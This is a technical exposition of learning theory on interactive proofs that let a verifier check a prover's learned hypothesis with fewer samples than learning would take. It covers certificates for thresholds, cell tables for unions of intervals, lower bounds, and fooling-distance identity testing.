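Goldwasser and colleagues use an identity tester to check all the claims at once. The events A₁, B₁, …, A_d, B_d, plus one for everything else, make 2d + 1 possible outcomes. The certificate gives a distribution over these outcomes, with probability ℓᵢ for each of Aᵢ and Bᵢ and 1 − 2ℓ for everything else. The verifier replaces each of its examples with the outcome it falls in and tests whether these outcomes match the certificate's distribution.

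In the odd-and-even example with d = 10,000, the prover claims that 20,000 regions are equally likely, but only 10,000 of them ever occur. Among 1,000 examples, the verifier should find about 25 pairs that share a region if the claim is true. It finds about 50, so it rejects the false certificate. This takes one example for every ten thresholds, and the verifier doesn't find out which of the d claims are false.

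The total error in the claimed probabilities is one to two times the total variation distance between the true distribution and the described one. A tester that rejects descriptions at a distance above ε/8 therefore rejects certificates with total error above ε/4.

### The guarantee and its cost

The complete protocol divides the allowed error ε among its steps:

1. The honest prover learns a hypothesis h with a loss of at most L(H) + ε/6. It sends h with a certificate for some ℓ of at least L(H)/2.
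2. The verifier estimates the loss of h to within ε/6, using order log(1/δ)/ε² examples. It rejects if the estimate is above 2ℓ + ε/3.
3. The verifier runs the identity tester on the certificate and rejects if the tester does.

An honest prover passes the second step because the estimate is at most L(H) + ε/3, and L(H) is at most 2ℓ. It passes the third step if its certificate is accurate enough.

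Now suppose the verifier accepts, and neither its estimate nor the tester has failed. By the second step, the loss of h is at most 2ℓ + ε/2. By the third step, L(H) is at least ℓ − ε/4, so 2ℓ is at most 2·L(H) + ε/2. Together these give

L(h) ≤ 2·L(H) + ε.

The verifier needs on the order of √d·log(d)·log(1/δ)/ε⁶ examples. For a fixed ε, this grows far more slowly with d than the d/ε² needed for learning, but the 1/ε⁶ factor makes it impractical. At ε = 10%, ignoring constants and the dependence on δ, verification takes fewer examples than learning only when d is above about 60 billion.

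The sixth power comes from the identity tester, which dates from 2001. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that a better tester would reduce it to 1/ε². Mutreja and Shafer use a tester with this rate, so their verifier needs order √d·log(1/δ)/ε² examples. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples for d = 10,000 and ε = 10%, compared with a million for learning. For the richer class of unions of k intervals, Bun and colleagues now reach √k/ε² without the factor 2.

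The protocol saves the verifier data but requires the honest prover to collect much more. The certificate must stay within the tester's tolerance, which shrinks roughly like 1/√d, so Goldwasser and colleagues have the prover estimate the probabilities in each of the d intervals to within about 1/d^1.5. The number of examples grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so the prover needs on the order of d³ examples, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε. For d = 100, that is on the order of a million examples, compared with about a hundred for learning. The protocol is still doubly efficient, because d³ is polynomial in d, but a company that sells models would have to collect far more data to prove that a model is good than to train it.

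### Is the saving really due to the prover?

The comparison so far is between factor-2 verification, which takes about √d examples, and exact learning. The factor 2 doesn't explain the whole saving, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a learner with the same leeway still needs at least order d/log d examples. They prove the same lower bound for estimating L(H), so the verifier can't replace the certificate with an estimate from its own roughly √d examples.

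The argument starts with the bound for estimating L(H), the lowest loss of any hypothesis in the class. This bound applies even to very rough estimates, so without a prover, telling a lowest loss of 1% from one of 49% takes on the order of d/log d examples.

The proof is a reduction from estimating the support size of a distribution, which is the number of different items that can occur. Each draw produces one of d possible items. Some items never occur, and each of the others has probability at least 1/d. Valiant and Valiant proved in 2010 that determining which of two fixed fractions of d is the support size takes order d/log d draws.

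Goldwasser and colleagues turn draws of items into labelled examples. In each interval i they fix two points, with the left one always labelled 1 and the right one always labelled 0. To produce an example, they toss a fair coin:

- On heads, they draw an item from the unknown distribution. If it is item i, the example is the left point of interval i, with label 1.
- On tails, they choose an interval uniformly at random. The example is the right point of that interval, with label 0.

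In each interval a threshold must get one of the two points wrong, and the best threshold sacrifices the less likely one. The right point has probability 1/(2d). The left point has half the probability of item i, which is zero if the item never occurs and at least 1/(2d) if it does. The lowest possible loss in the interval is therefore 0 if the item never occurs and exactly 1/(2d) if it does. Adding up over all intervals gives

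L(H) = (number of items that occur)/(2d).

Each example uses at most one draw, so an algorithm that could estimate L(H) from few examples could also estimate the number of items from few draws. That would contradict the lower bound.

It may seem surprising that counting items is so hard, when a verifier can check a described distribution with about √d samples by counting matching pairs. Matching pairs don't determine the number of items if some items are more common than others. Take d = 1,200,000 and compare two cases:

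- 600,000 items occur, each with probability 2/d. The reduction gives L(H) = 25%.
- 900,000 items occur, of which 100,000 have probability 4/d and 800,000 have probability 1/d. The reduction gives L(H) = 37.5%.

The chance that two draws match is the sum of the squared probabilities. This is 2/d in both cases, so counting matching pairs doesn't help tell them apart. Counting matching triples would, but triples only start to appear after about d^(2/3) draws, and other pairs of distributions also have the same chance of a matching triple.

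A prover that knows the distribution avoids this difficulty by stating which items occur and how likely each one is. The verifier then only has to check this description.

The bound for learning with a factor of 2 follows from the bound for estimating L(H). Suppose a learner could find, with high probability, a hypothesis with a loss of at most 2·L(H) + ε, where ε is at most 1/32. A constant number of further examples would give an estimate of that hypothesis's loss to within 1/32. If L(H) is at most 1/8, the estimate is at most 2/8 + 2/32 = 10/32. If L(H) is at least 3/8, every hypothesis has a loss of at least 12/32, so the estimate is at least 11/32. The estimate would therefore show whether L(H) is below 1/8 or above 3/8, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that determining this takes order d/log d examples. Their bound holds even if L(H) is guaranteed to be above zero, so it doesn't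 come from the realizable case, where a factor of 2 makes no difference.

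## Can a verifier reach the exact optimum with few samples?

The factor of 2 in Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol comes from the certificate, which counts only the mistakes on one side of a threshold. Mutreja and Shafer replace the certificate with a summary of the data that lets the verifier calculate the loss of every hypothesis in the class to within ε/2. The verifier then chooses the hypothesis with the lowest calculated loss, so the prover doesn't need to propose one. The chosen hypothesis's true loss is at most L(H) + ε.

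Each hypothesis is a union of d intervals on the line from 0 to 1 and gives label 1 to points inside the intervals. For example, a hospital might use two intervals to flag blood potassium levels that are too low or too high. As in Mutreja and Shafer's paper, d is the number of intervals, so the VC dimension is 2d and learning takes on the order of 2d/ε² examples.

Goldwasser and colleagues' class has one threshold in each of d stretches of the line. It is a restricted version of this one, because each of its hypotheses assigns the label 1 to at most d intervals. Mutreja and Shafer's method works for both classes.

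### Summarising the data in cells

The prover can't send a probability for each input, because there are infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1. But the label that a union of d intervals assigns changes only at its 2d endpoints. Suppose the prover cuts the line into k cells, each containing a fraction 1/k of all examples. At most 2d cells can have an endpoint inside them. In every other cell, the hypothesis gives all inputs the same label, so its mistakes there are exactly the examples with the opposite label.

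For each cell, the prover therefore sends the share of all examples that fall in it with label 0 and the share with label 1. These numbers determine the loss of any hypothesis except for its mistakes in the cells that contain its endpoints, which together hold at most a fraction 2d/k of the examples. Mutreja and Shafer set k = 12d/ε, which makes this fraction ε/6. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, there are 12,000 cells, and at most 200 of them contain an endpoint of any given hypothesis.

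The cells must have equal weight rather than equal length. If the prover cut the line into equal lengths and most examples fell in one cell, the summary would not show where the labels change within that cell.

The summary can distinguish populations for which the same certificate is valid. In the factor-2 example, the verifier accepted the interval from 0.5 to 1, with a loss of 20%, in both populations, although it was the best choice only in population 1. Now cut each population into ten cells, each with 10% of the examples:

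- In population 1, each of the first five cells has 8% of all examples with label 0 and 2% with label 1. The last five have the reverse.
- In population 2, the first four cells contain only label 0, the fifth only label 1, the sixth only label 0, and the last four only label 1.

The verifier can calculate from the second summary that an interval starting after the fourth cell is wrong only on the sixth, so it chooses that interval and gets a loss of 10%. A prover could try to hide this by sending the summary of population 1 instead. According to that summary, the first two cells, which run from 0 to 0.2, should contain 16% of examples with label 0. They contain 32% in population 2, so an identity tester can detect the false summary.

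### The protocol

1. The prover draws its examples and cuts the line into k cells with equally many examples in each. For each cell and each label, it calculates the fraction of its examples that fall in that cell with that label. It sends the verifier the cells and the table of 2k fractions.
2. The verifier checks that the two fractions for each cell add up to 1/k, and rejects if they don't.
3. The verifier draws fresh examples and replaces each input with the cell that contains it, which leaves 2k possible outcomes. It runs an identity tester on these outcomes. The tester rejects with probability at least 1 − δ/2 if the table is more than ε/6 from the truth in total variation distance.
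4. If the tester accepts, the verifier finds the union of d intervals with the lowest loss on the table and outputs it.

The last step needs no data and little computation. The verifier can treat each cell as a single point, so it only has to choose which cells to label 1, with those cells forming at most d unbroken runs. It can go through the cells from left to right and record, at each one, the smallest loss that any labelling can achieve up to that point, for every possible number of runs so far and either label of the current cell. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this takes a few million steps.

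Without the check in step 2, a prover could cheat by sending an accurate table. Suppose every input below 0.5 has label 0 and every input above 0.5 has label 1. The prover sends a table with a single cell that covers the whole line, with 50% of the examples under each label. The tester accepts this table because it is accurate. But every hypothesis that treats the line as one cell has a loss of 50% on the table, so the verifier might label everything 0, even though the hypothesis given by the interval from 0.5 to 1 makes no mistakes.

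Mutreja and Shafer state their theorem for every distribution on the line, but step 1 assumes that the prover can cut its sample into equal parts. That isn't possible if the input is age in whole years, for example, because everyone aged 40 has to go in the same cell. A simple fix is to give each common input its own cell. Every hypothesis gives a single input just one label, so this cell can have any weight without making the calculated losses less accurate. The verifier then only needs to check that no other cell has weight above 1/k.

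### Why a cheating prover fails

As with certificates, it is enough to consider one arbitrary table. Mutreja and Shafer distinguish two cases.

In the first case, the table is more than ε/6 from the true distribution over cells and labels, and the tester rejects it with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

In the second case, the table is within ε/6 of the truth. The tester may accept it, so the proof has to show that the table is good enough to use. Take any union of d intervals and compare its true loss with its loss on the table. Mutreja and Shafer bound the difference by adding up three errors:

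- The table may give slightly wrong shares of the labels. This changes the calculated loss by at most ε/6, the distance between the table and the truth.
- The table gives no information about where the labels lie within a cell, which matters only in the cells with endpoints. There are at most 2d of these, and each has weight 1/k in the table, so their total weight in the table is at most 2d/k = ε/6.
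- The true weight of those cells may be larger than their weight in the table, for instance because a cheating prover has made some of them too wide. The difference is again at most ε/6.

The table therefore misstates the loss of every hypothesis in the class by at most ε/2. Write L̃ for the loss on the table, h for the verifier's choice, and g for any other hypothesis in the class. The verifier chose h because L̃(h) ≤ L̃(g), so

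L(h) ≤ L̃(h) + ε/2 ≤ L̃(g) + ε/2 ≤ L(g) + ε.

Since this holds for every g, the loss of h is at most L(H) + ε. The verifier can output a worse hypothesis only if the tester wrongly accepts a table from the first case, which happens with probability at most δ/2.

The bound of ε/2 is somewhat loose, because it counts the distance between the table and the truth twice. If a hypothesis's true loss is higher than its loss on the table, its true mistakes all lie either in cells with endpoints or among the wrongly labelled examples in the other cells. Together these form a single event, whose true probability is at most ε/6 higher than its probability under the table. The cells with endpoints add at most another ε/6. A similar argument applies when the true loss is lower, so each loss on the table is within ε/3 of the true loss. This refinement isn't in Mutreja and Shafer's proof. It would let the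 verifier run the tester at distance ε/3 instead of ε/6 and get the same guarantee with a quarter of the examples.

### What the verifier and the prover must collect

The identity tester needs order √n·log(1/δ)/ε² examples for n outcomes. Here n = 2k = 24d/ε, so the number of outcomes itself grows as ε shrinks. The verifier therefore needs order

√d · log(1/δ)/ε^2.5

examples, with an exponent of 2.5 instead of the tester's 2. Bun and colleagues later removed the extra factor of 1/√ε and also gave a protocol for unions of rectangles. Shafer (2023), in *Topics in the Theory of Learning*, describes the gap between learning and verification as quadratic in such cases, since one grows with d and the other with √d, and a lower bound of order √d for every class rules out a larger gap.

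An honest prover always passes the check in step 2, because it has put the same number of its examples in each cell. To pass the identity test reliably, it also has to send a very accurate table. The tester is guaranteed to accept with probability at least 1 − δ/2 only if the table is within ε/(6√n) of the truth. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, there are n = 24,000 outcomes, and the table may be off by only about 0.01 percentage points in total.

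By uniform convergence, the number of examples the prover needs is roughly the number of outcomes divided by the square of the allowed error. The number of outcomes is of order d/ε and the squared error is of order ε³/d, which gives d²/ε⁴. With the logarithmic terms, Mutreja and Shafer's bound is

order (d²·log(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε⁴.

The prover chooses its cells after seeing its examples, so strictly the argument has to cover every way of cutting the line into k cells, but this changes only the constant. The protocol is doubly efficient. The number of examples its prover needs grows more slowly with d than the d³ of Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol, but it is still far more than the order d/ε² needed to learn a good hypothesis.

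This narrow tolerance affects only the prover. Mutreja and Shafer point out that the verifier would need the same number of examples even if the tester tolerated an error of only ε/eⁿ. The verifier also needs no extra examples to get the tolerance of ε/√n. Canonne and colleagues explain that some of the best testers have it automatically because they work with squared differences between probabilities.

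A different tester might greatly reduce the number of samples the prover needs. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017) describes an earlier result that order √n/ε² samples are also enough for a tester to tolerate errors measured by chi-squared distance. This distance is the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared error in the stated probability divided by the stated probability. An honest prover can make it small enough with roughly n/ε² samples if it adds one to every count before calculating the fractions, so that no outcome has a stated probability of zero. For unions of intervals, this suggests that the prover would need about d/ε³ samples instead of d²/ε⁴. Mutreja and Shafer don't use such a tester, and a full proof would have to account for how the prover chooses the cells.

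### How large must the class be before verification saves data?

Comparing verification with learning by order of growth alone is misleading because it omits the protocol's constant factors. The protocol runs its tester at distance ε/6, which multiplies the number of examples by 36, and on 24d/ε outcomes, which contributes a factor of √24. Without these factors, verification would seem to need fewer examples than learning for any union of three or more intervals at ε = 0.1, since √d/ε^2.5 is then smaller than 2d/ε².

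The following calculation includes these two factors. It is an illustration and not a result of Mutreja and Shafer's paper. It sets the unstated constants in the bounds for testing and learning to 1 and leaves out log(1/δ). The verifier then needs

√(24d/ε) · 36/ε²

examples, and a learner needs 2d/ε². These are equal when d = 7,776/ε. At ε = 0.1, verification takes fewer examples only above about 78,000 intervals, and at ε = 0.01 only above about 778,000.

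The table gives the figures for ε = 0.1. The last column is for the honest prover and uses the formula 36·(24d/ε)²/ε², which follows the same conventions and also leaves out the logarithm of d/ε.

| Intervals (d) | Learner | Verifier | Honest prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 560,000 | 2 × 10¹² |
| 10,000 | 2 million | 5.6 million | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 78,000 | 15.6 million | 15.6 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
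| 1 million | 200 million | 56 million | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| 100 million | 20 billion | 560 million | 2 × 10²⁴ |

With 100 intervals, a buyer using the protocol would need 28 times as many examples as she would to learn the best hypothesis herself. Above the break-even point, the protocol requires fewer examples than learning, by a factor that grows with the square root of d. Learning takes between three and four times as many examples as the protocol at a million intervals, and about 36 times as many at 100 million.

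The break-even point depends on the square of the ratio between the constants, so it is very sensitive to them. If the true constant for the identity tester were twice the constant for learning, the break-even point at ε = 0.1 would rise to about 311,000 intervals. Running the tester at distance ε/3, as the tighter count of errors allows, would lower it to about 4,900. By the same conventions, learning a union of 4,900 intervals takes about a million examples, and the honest prover would need about 10¹⁵.

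## How few samples can a verifier get by with?

The verifiers for thresholds and unions of intervals need a number of examples that grows with √d. Mutreja and Shafer proved that, for any class of VC dimension d, a verifier that has to work for every distribution needs at least order √d/ε² examples, whatever the protocol. Learning takes order d/ε², so a prover can reduce the verifier's data by a factor of about √d at most, and by far less for some classes.

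### Noise against a hidden rule

The first version of the paper, from 2022, contains a simpler proof that gives the √d without the dependence on ε. Mutreja and Shafer set ε and δ to 1/3, take a set of d inputs that the class shatters, and draw inputs uniformly from this set. They then compare two ways of producing labels:

- Noise: a fair coin decides the label of each example afresh. Every function, inside the class or outside it, then has a loss of exactly 1/2.
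- A hidden rule: someone picks one of the 2^d possible labellings of the set at random, and every example follows it. The class shatters the set, so some hypothesis agrees with the rule and the lowest loss is 0.

As in the earlier example with a million inputs, a sample in which no input repeats has the same distribution in both cases. The chance of any repeat among t examples is at most t²/(2d) by the birthday calculation, so the total variation distance between the two kinds of sample is also at most t²/(2d).

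Any test that is correct with probability at least 7/12 in both cases outputs "rule" with probability at least 7/12 under a rule and at most 5/12 under noise. These probabilities differ by at least 1/6, so the distance between the samples must also be at least 1/6, which requires at least √(d/3) examples.

### A tester that plays the prover itself

The test just described has no prover. Mutreja and Shafer show that adding one does not make the two cases much easier to tell apart, by turning any verification protocol into a test of that kind.

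The tester gives the verifier examples from the unknown distribution. To supply a prover, it runs the honest prover's algorithm on simulated data from the noise distribution. The noise distribution is fully known, so the tester can generate as much of this data as the prover needs by choosing inputs at random and tossing coins for the labels. It passes messages between the two algorithms until the verifier stops. If the verifier outputs a hypothesis, the tester measures the hypothesis's error rate on 179 fresh examples from the unknown distribution. The tester answers "rule" if the verifier rejected or the error rate is at most 5/12, and "noise" otherwise.

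Suppose the unknown distribution is noise. The simulated prover then behaves exactly like an honest one, so by completeness the verifier outputs a hypothesis with probability at least 2/3. That hypothesis has a loss of 1/2, so its error rate on the test set is above 5/12 with probability at least 11/12. The tester is therefore right with probability at least 1 − 1/3 − 1/12 = 7/12.

Now suppose the labels follow a rule. The simulated prover is describing the wrong distribution, which makes it a cheating prover, and soundness covers every cheating prover. With probability at least 2/3 the verifier either rejects or outputs a hypothesis with a loss of at most 1/3. In the second case the test set shows an error rate of at most 5/12 with probability at least 11/12. The tester is again right with probability at least 7/12. (The 2022 version prints a cut-off of 1/3 instead of 5/12. That is too low,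 because a hypothesis with a loss of 1/3 will often err on slightly more than a third of a test set.)

The verifier's examples and the 179 test examples must therefore add up to at least √(d/3). For d = 1,000,000, the verifier needs about 400 examples even at this very lax accuracy.

The argument limits only the number of examples from the unknown distribution. The tester can use unlimited time and simulated data, so the bound holds however powerful the honest prover is and however many messages it exchanges with the verifier. The bound also holds for improper verifiers, since no function has a loss below 1/2 under noise. It extends to factor-α verification because the lowest loss under a rule is 0, and multiplying it by α leaves the benchmark at 0. The √d in Goldwasser and colleagues' factor-2 protocol for thresholds is therefore also the best possible, apart from the logarithm.

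The √n figure for checking a list of edges in a graph comes from a similar argument. Mutreja and Shafer divide the vertices into groups of three and compare a graph with one edge in every group to a graph with an edge in only half the groups. In both cases, a prover can claim that every group has an edge. The verifier can't detect the invented edges until its sample contains some edge twice.

### Slightly biased labels

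A hidden rule is easy to recognise once inputs repeat, because a repeated input always has the same label. The published proof makes the bound depend on ε by replacing the rule with a slight bias. For a labelling h of the shattered set and a bias γ between 0 and 1, each example has the label h(x) with probability (1 + γ)/2 and the opposite label otherwise. The hypothesis that agrees with h has a loss of (1 − γ)/2, which is the lowest any function can achieve.

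Repeated inputs now give only weak evidence. Two labels of the same input agree with probability 1/2 under noise and (1 + γ²)/2 under a bias. If d = 10,000 and γ = 0.4, a sample of 1,000 examples contains about 50 pairs with the same input. About 25 of these should agree under noise and 29 under the bias, but chance moves the count by about 3.5. In general, a sample of t examples contains about t²/(2d) such pairs, and the expected excess of agreements overtakes the random variation once t reaches about √(2d)/γ².

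This calculation covers one particular test. A bound that Paninski proved in 2008 covers all of them. Choose h at random and compare t examples with bias γ towards h to t examples of pure noise. The total variation distance between the two samples is at most

½ · √(exp(t²γ⁴/d) − 1).

The formula comes from comparing biased distributions with each other. For two labellings h and h′, let c be the fraction of inputs on which they agree minus the fraction on which they differ. A standard inequality bounds the distance by half the square root of

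(the average of (1 + γ²c)^t over random h and h′) − 1.

For two random labellings, c is usually within about 1/√d of zero, so each factor is very close to 1. The average stays near 1 until tγ² is comparable to √d, which is the same threshold as for counting agreements.

As before, the tester simulates an honest prover for noise. Let the bias γ be 8ε, which is possible if ε is at most 1/8. The lowest loss is then 1/2 − 4ε, so a sound verifier must reject or output a hypothesis with loss at most 1/2 − 3ε. Under noise the loss is 1/2. The tester can tell these losses apart with order 1/ε² test examples, and it is again right with probability at least 7/12. By Paninski's bound, the tester needs at least about 0.32·√d/γ² examples in all, or 0.005·√d/ε². Subtracting the test examples leaves order √d/ε² for the verifier when d is large.

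Mutreja and Shafer's published proof uses a bias of 4ε and states that the lowest loss is 1/2 − 4ε, but with that bias it is 1/2 − 2ε. They also drop a factor of 16 when they substitute 4ε into Paninski's bound. Doubling the bias fixes the first error, and the second affects only the constant, so the theorem's growth rate is still correct for small ε, although its printed constant is wrong.

The corrected constant is small. With the bias of 8ε, subtracting the test examples leaves no positive bound until d exceeds about 12,000. At d = 1,000,000 and ε = 5%, the verifier needs at least 1,800 examples. For smaller d, a bound of order 1/ε² holds even if every example has the same input. If the label 1 has probability 1/2 − 2ε at that input, a prover can act as though the probability were 1/2 + 2ε, and a verifier with too few examples can't tell that it should choose the other label.

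For unions of intervals, the protocol by Bun and colleagues reaches √d/ε², so the lower bound can't be raised for all classes at once.

### A class where the prover hardly helps

A proper verifier cannot check every class with about √d examples. Goldwasser and colleagues had already constructed classes for which it needs about as many examples as a learner, apart from a logarithmic factor.

The construction starts with n = 2d² inputs. The class is a large random collection of balanced functions, meaning functions that label exactly half of the inputs 1 and the other half 0. Every label in the data is 1, but the verifier doesn't know this or how likely each input is.

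Each hypothesis in the class labels half of the inputs 0 and is wrong on exactly those inputs, so its loss is their total probability. To find a nearly best hypothesis, the verifier has to find one whose 0-labeled half has nearly the lowest total probability that the class allows.

Suppose someone secretly picks a member f of the class and spreads all the probability evenly over the d² inputs that f labels 1, so the other d² inputs never occur. Then f has zero loss, while a typical other member has a loss of about 1/2, because two random halves overlap in about a quarter of all inputs, which is half of the inputs that occur.

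If an honest prover sends f, the verifier can use a test set to confirm that f is good. But the protocol must also work when all 2d² inputs are equally likely. Every member of the class then has the same loss, 1/2, and an honest prover must still be able to get one accepted. A cheating prover can exploit this by behaving as if the inputs were equally likely when they are concentrated on a hidden half. Unless the verifier detects this, it will accept a hypothesis unrelated to f.

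The verifier has two ways to notice that only half of the inputs occur. It could look for repeated inputs, which would be twice as common. By the birthday calculation, repeats start to appear after about √n examples, which is order d. Or it could search the class for functions that label all of its examples 1. Each new example rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so a few examples are enough if the class is small. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore include so many functions, about n^(3√n), that plenty of them fit any set of √n inputs.

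The size of the class also limits its VC dimension to the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions, which is of order d·log d. Learning the class therefore takes at most order d·log d examples for a fixed ε.

### Two hidden halves and one hypothesis

To prove that order d examples are necessary, Goldwasser and colleagues show that a verifier with fewer would have to output one hypothesis that suits two incompatible distributions. They use three properties, which a random choice of functions has with high probability when d is large:

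- If someone picks a random member and draws the verifier's examples from the inputs it labels 1, the sample is within δ in total variation distance of one drawn uniformly from all inputs.
- Any two members both assign the label 1 to at most 3n/8 inputs. For two random halves, the expected number is n/4.
- For every set of at most √n inputs, at least 1/δ members label the whole set 1.

Pick a random member f₁ and draw the verifier's examples from the inputs that f₁ labels 1. Then pick f₂ at random from all the members that label every one of these examples 1. Given the sample, f₁ and f₂ are each equally likely to be any of these members, so the sample is as likely to have come from f₂ as from f₁. By the third property, f₁ and f₂ differ with probability at least 1 − δ.

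Suppose the verifier runs on this sample with a prover that behaves honestly for the uniform distribution. The sample looks nearly uniform, so the verifier outputs some hypothesis h with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Soundness must hold for both the distribution for f₁ and the distribution for f₂, so h has loss at most ε under both, except with probability 2δ.

A loss of at most ε under the first distribution means that h labels at least (1 − ε)·n/2 of f₁'s inputs 1. The same goes for f₂. But h comes from the class, so it labels only n/2 inputs 1 in total. To fit both groups into that half, they must overlap in at least

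2·(1 − ε)·n/2 − n/2 = n/2 − εn

inputs. For ε below 1/8 this is more than 3n/8, which contradicts the second property. The probabilities of everything that could go wrong add up to at most 5δ, so for δ below 1/5 the contradiction really occurs with positive probability.

The bound has the right order, because the prover can send a complete table of probabilities, and when there are 2d² inputs the verifier can test that table with order d/ε² examples. So for a fixed ε the verifier needs order d examples, and learning needs at most a logarithmic factor more.

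That factor isn't small at realistic sizes. With δ = 10%, the proof rules out only verifiers that use fewer than about 0.14d examples. At d = 10,000, this is about 1,400 examples, while the bound on the VC dimension is 1.2 million. The result concerns growth rates, so it doesn't rule out a useful saving on a class of a particular size.

### Why the verifier has to be proper

Every label in these distributions is 1, so the function that labels everything 1 makes no mistakes. It isn't in the class, because every member labels half of the inputs 0, but an improper verifier may output it anyway. The prover proposes this constant function, and the verifier checks it with the same small test set as in the realizable case, whatever the value of d.

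The proof uses properness when it counts the inputs that h labels 1. If h did not have to be proper, it could label all n inputs 1 and suit f₁ and f₂ equally well. A buyer who only wants accurate predictions has no reason to insist on a member of the class, so this lower bound may not matter to her. It matters if she needs a model of a particular form, for instance one that can run on a small device or that a doctor can read.

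Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the same workaround is available whenever the label is a function of the input. The prover sends that function, which may lie far outside the class, and the verifier uses on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples to check that its loss is near zero. The remaining difficulties are computational, since the prover has to find the function and describe it briefly, and the verifier has to be able to evaluate it. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* also reports protocols in this setting whose verifiers need fewer than √d examples. One is for functions that polynomial-size circuits can compute, and its honest prover has unlimited computing power.

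These protocols don't contradict Mutreja and Shafer's bound, which relies on the verifier having to accept something when the labels are pure noise. If every input has a fixed label, a repeated input can't have purely random labels, so a verifier can reject if it sees them.

### What about improper verifiers in general?

Goldwasser and colleagues left open how many examples an improper verifier needs when labels may be noisy. Mutreja and Shafer wrote in 2023 that some classes probably require order d examples from any verifier, up to logarithmic factors. Nobody seems to have published a proof or refutation since. In July 2026, Bun and colleagues published a new lower bound, but it applies to testable verification, a variant that ties completeness to an assumed distribution of inputs.

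The conjecture appears to follow from combining the two proofs above. Neither paper contains this argument, and it still needs independent checking, but its steps are elementary.

The class consists of 2^d functions on d² equally likely inputs, with each function's labels chosen by independent fair coin tosses. Its VC dimension is at most d, because shattering d + 1 inputs would take twice as many functions. As in the birthday proof, the argument compares labels that are pure noise with labels that follow a random member of the class.

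A sample of d/2 examples contains a repeated input with probability at most 1/8. If no input repeats, noise makes all 2^(d/2) label patterns equally likely, and a random member of the class makes them almost equally likely. This is because, on any d/2 inputs, each pattern should fit about 2^(d/2) of the class's 2^d functions. For large d, the chance that any of these counts is off by even 1% is negligible, since there are only about (2d²)^(d/2) combinations of pattern and inputs, and the chance of such an error in each one shrinks like exp(−2^(d/2)/30,000).

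The distance between the two kinds of sample is therefore barely above 1/8, but the tester needs a distance of at least 1/6. The rest of the birthday proof, including the simulated prover, applies unchanged. At ε = δ = 1/3, any verifier for this class, proper or improper, needs at least about d/2 − 179 examples. For d = 10,000, that is roughly 4,800. Learning to the same accuracy takes on the order of d examples.

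The constant function doesn't help here, because under noise it has a loss of 1/2 like every other function. On a shattered set of d inputs, repeated inputs reveal noise after about √d examples. Here there are so many more inputs that repeats only become likely after order d examples, and by then a learner has nearly enough data to pick out the right function.

If this argument is right, verifying one class can take about √d times as many samples as verifying another with the same VC dimension, even for improper verifiers. Mutreja and Shafer already suspected that the VC dimension doesn't determine how many samples verification takes, and they listed finding a quantity that does as an open problem.

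## What property of a class decides the cost of verifying it?

A verifier needs about √d examples for unions of intervals, where d is the VC dimension, but a proper verifier needs nearly d for Goldwasser and colleagues' random class of balanced functions. Some property other than the VC dimension must explain the difference, and Bun and colleagues look for it in distribution testing. When a prover describes the data, the verifier only needs to check that every hypothesis in the class has nearly the same loss on the described data as on the real data. Bun and colleagues ask how many examples this check takes.

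### Differences that a simple rule can detect

Total variation distance takes every event into account. Bun and colleagues count only the events that some function in a fixed class F can pick out. They call these functions distinguishers and define the fooling distance between P and Q as

dist_F(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(f = 1) − Q(f = 1)| over all f in F.

If F contains every function with values 0 and 1, this is total variation distance. Bun and colleagues assume that whenever F contains f, it also contains 1 − f.

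The fooling distance also measures how well F can tell the two distributions apart. Given an equal mix of samples from P and Q, the best function in F guesses a sample's source incorrectly with probability (1 − dist_F)/2. At a distance of 0.2, for example, it is wrong 40% of the time.

An identity tester against F receives a complete description of a reference distribution and samples from an unknown distribution P. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must

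- accept if P is exactly the reference distribution;
- reject if the fooling distance between them is more than ε.

Bun and colleagues illustrate this with patients who have a certain disease. Each patient has n yes-or-no medical features, and in the general population all 2ⁿ combinations are equally likely. Either the patients' features follow this uniform distribution too, or a small decision tree picks out a group whose share among the patients is more than ε above its share in the population. (A decision tree checks one feature at a time, and which feature it checks next depends on the result.) In the second case, the tree is a simple rule linking the features to the disease.

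An ordinary identity tester needs on the order of 2^(n/2) patients for n features, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 features. Trees with at most s nodes have a VC dimension d of order s·log(ns), which is roughly 220 for 20 nodes and 100 features. By uniform convergence, on the order of d/ε² patients are enough to estimate how often each tree in the class outputs 1 to within ε. For ε = 10%, that is 22,000 patients, ignoring constants.

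The test saves samples because it ignores differences that no small tree can detect. Suppose every patient has an even number of "yes" features, and all such combinations are equally likely. Half of all combinations never occur, so the total variation distance from the uniform distribution is 1/2. But a tree with 20 nodes checks fewer than 20 features of any one patient, and those features are still uniformly random. The fooling distance is therefore zero, and the tester may accept.

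### How well a class can fit coin tosses

The d/ε² bound holds for every reference distribution. For a particular one, Bun and colleagues replace the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can fit random labels. Draw m inputs x₁, …, x_m from P and toss a fair coin for each, so that σᵢ is +1 or −1. Then find the function in F that agrees with the tosses as much as possible. Write f±(x) for 2f(x) − 1, which turns the values 0 and 1 into −1 and +1. The Rademacher complexity is

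R_m(F, P) is the average, over inputs and tosses, of the largest value of |σ₁f±(x₁) + … + σ_m f±(x_m)|/m over all f in F.

If the best function matches 80% of the tosses, the value is 0.6. For a class that can label the inputs in every possible way, the value is 1. As m grows, the tosses become harder to fit, and the complexity is at most of order √(d/m).

The complexity also depends on where the inputs fall. If 20,000 inputs are spread evenly over a line, unions of 10,000 intervals can fit any sequence of tosses, so the complexity is 1. If the inputs instead come from a measuring device that can report only ten values, all equally likely, each value gets about 2,000 tosses, but a function can give it only one label. The complexity is then about 0.02, although the class and its VC dimension are the same.

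For the upper bound, if the Rademacher complexity R_m(F, P_ref) is at most ε/16, where P_ref is the reference distribution, then m examples plus order log(1/δ)/ε² more are enough for an identity tester. The tester first estimates the Rademacher complexity from its own sample and rejects if the estimate is too high for P_ref. Otherwise, the sample frequencies are accurate for all functions in F at once, and the tester compares them with the frequencies expected under P_ref.

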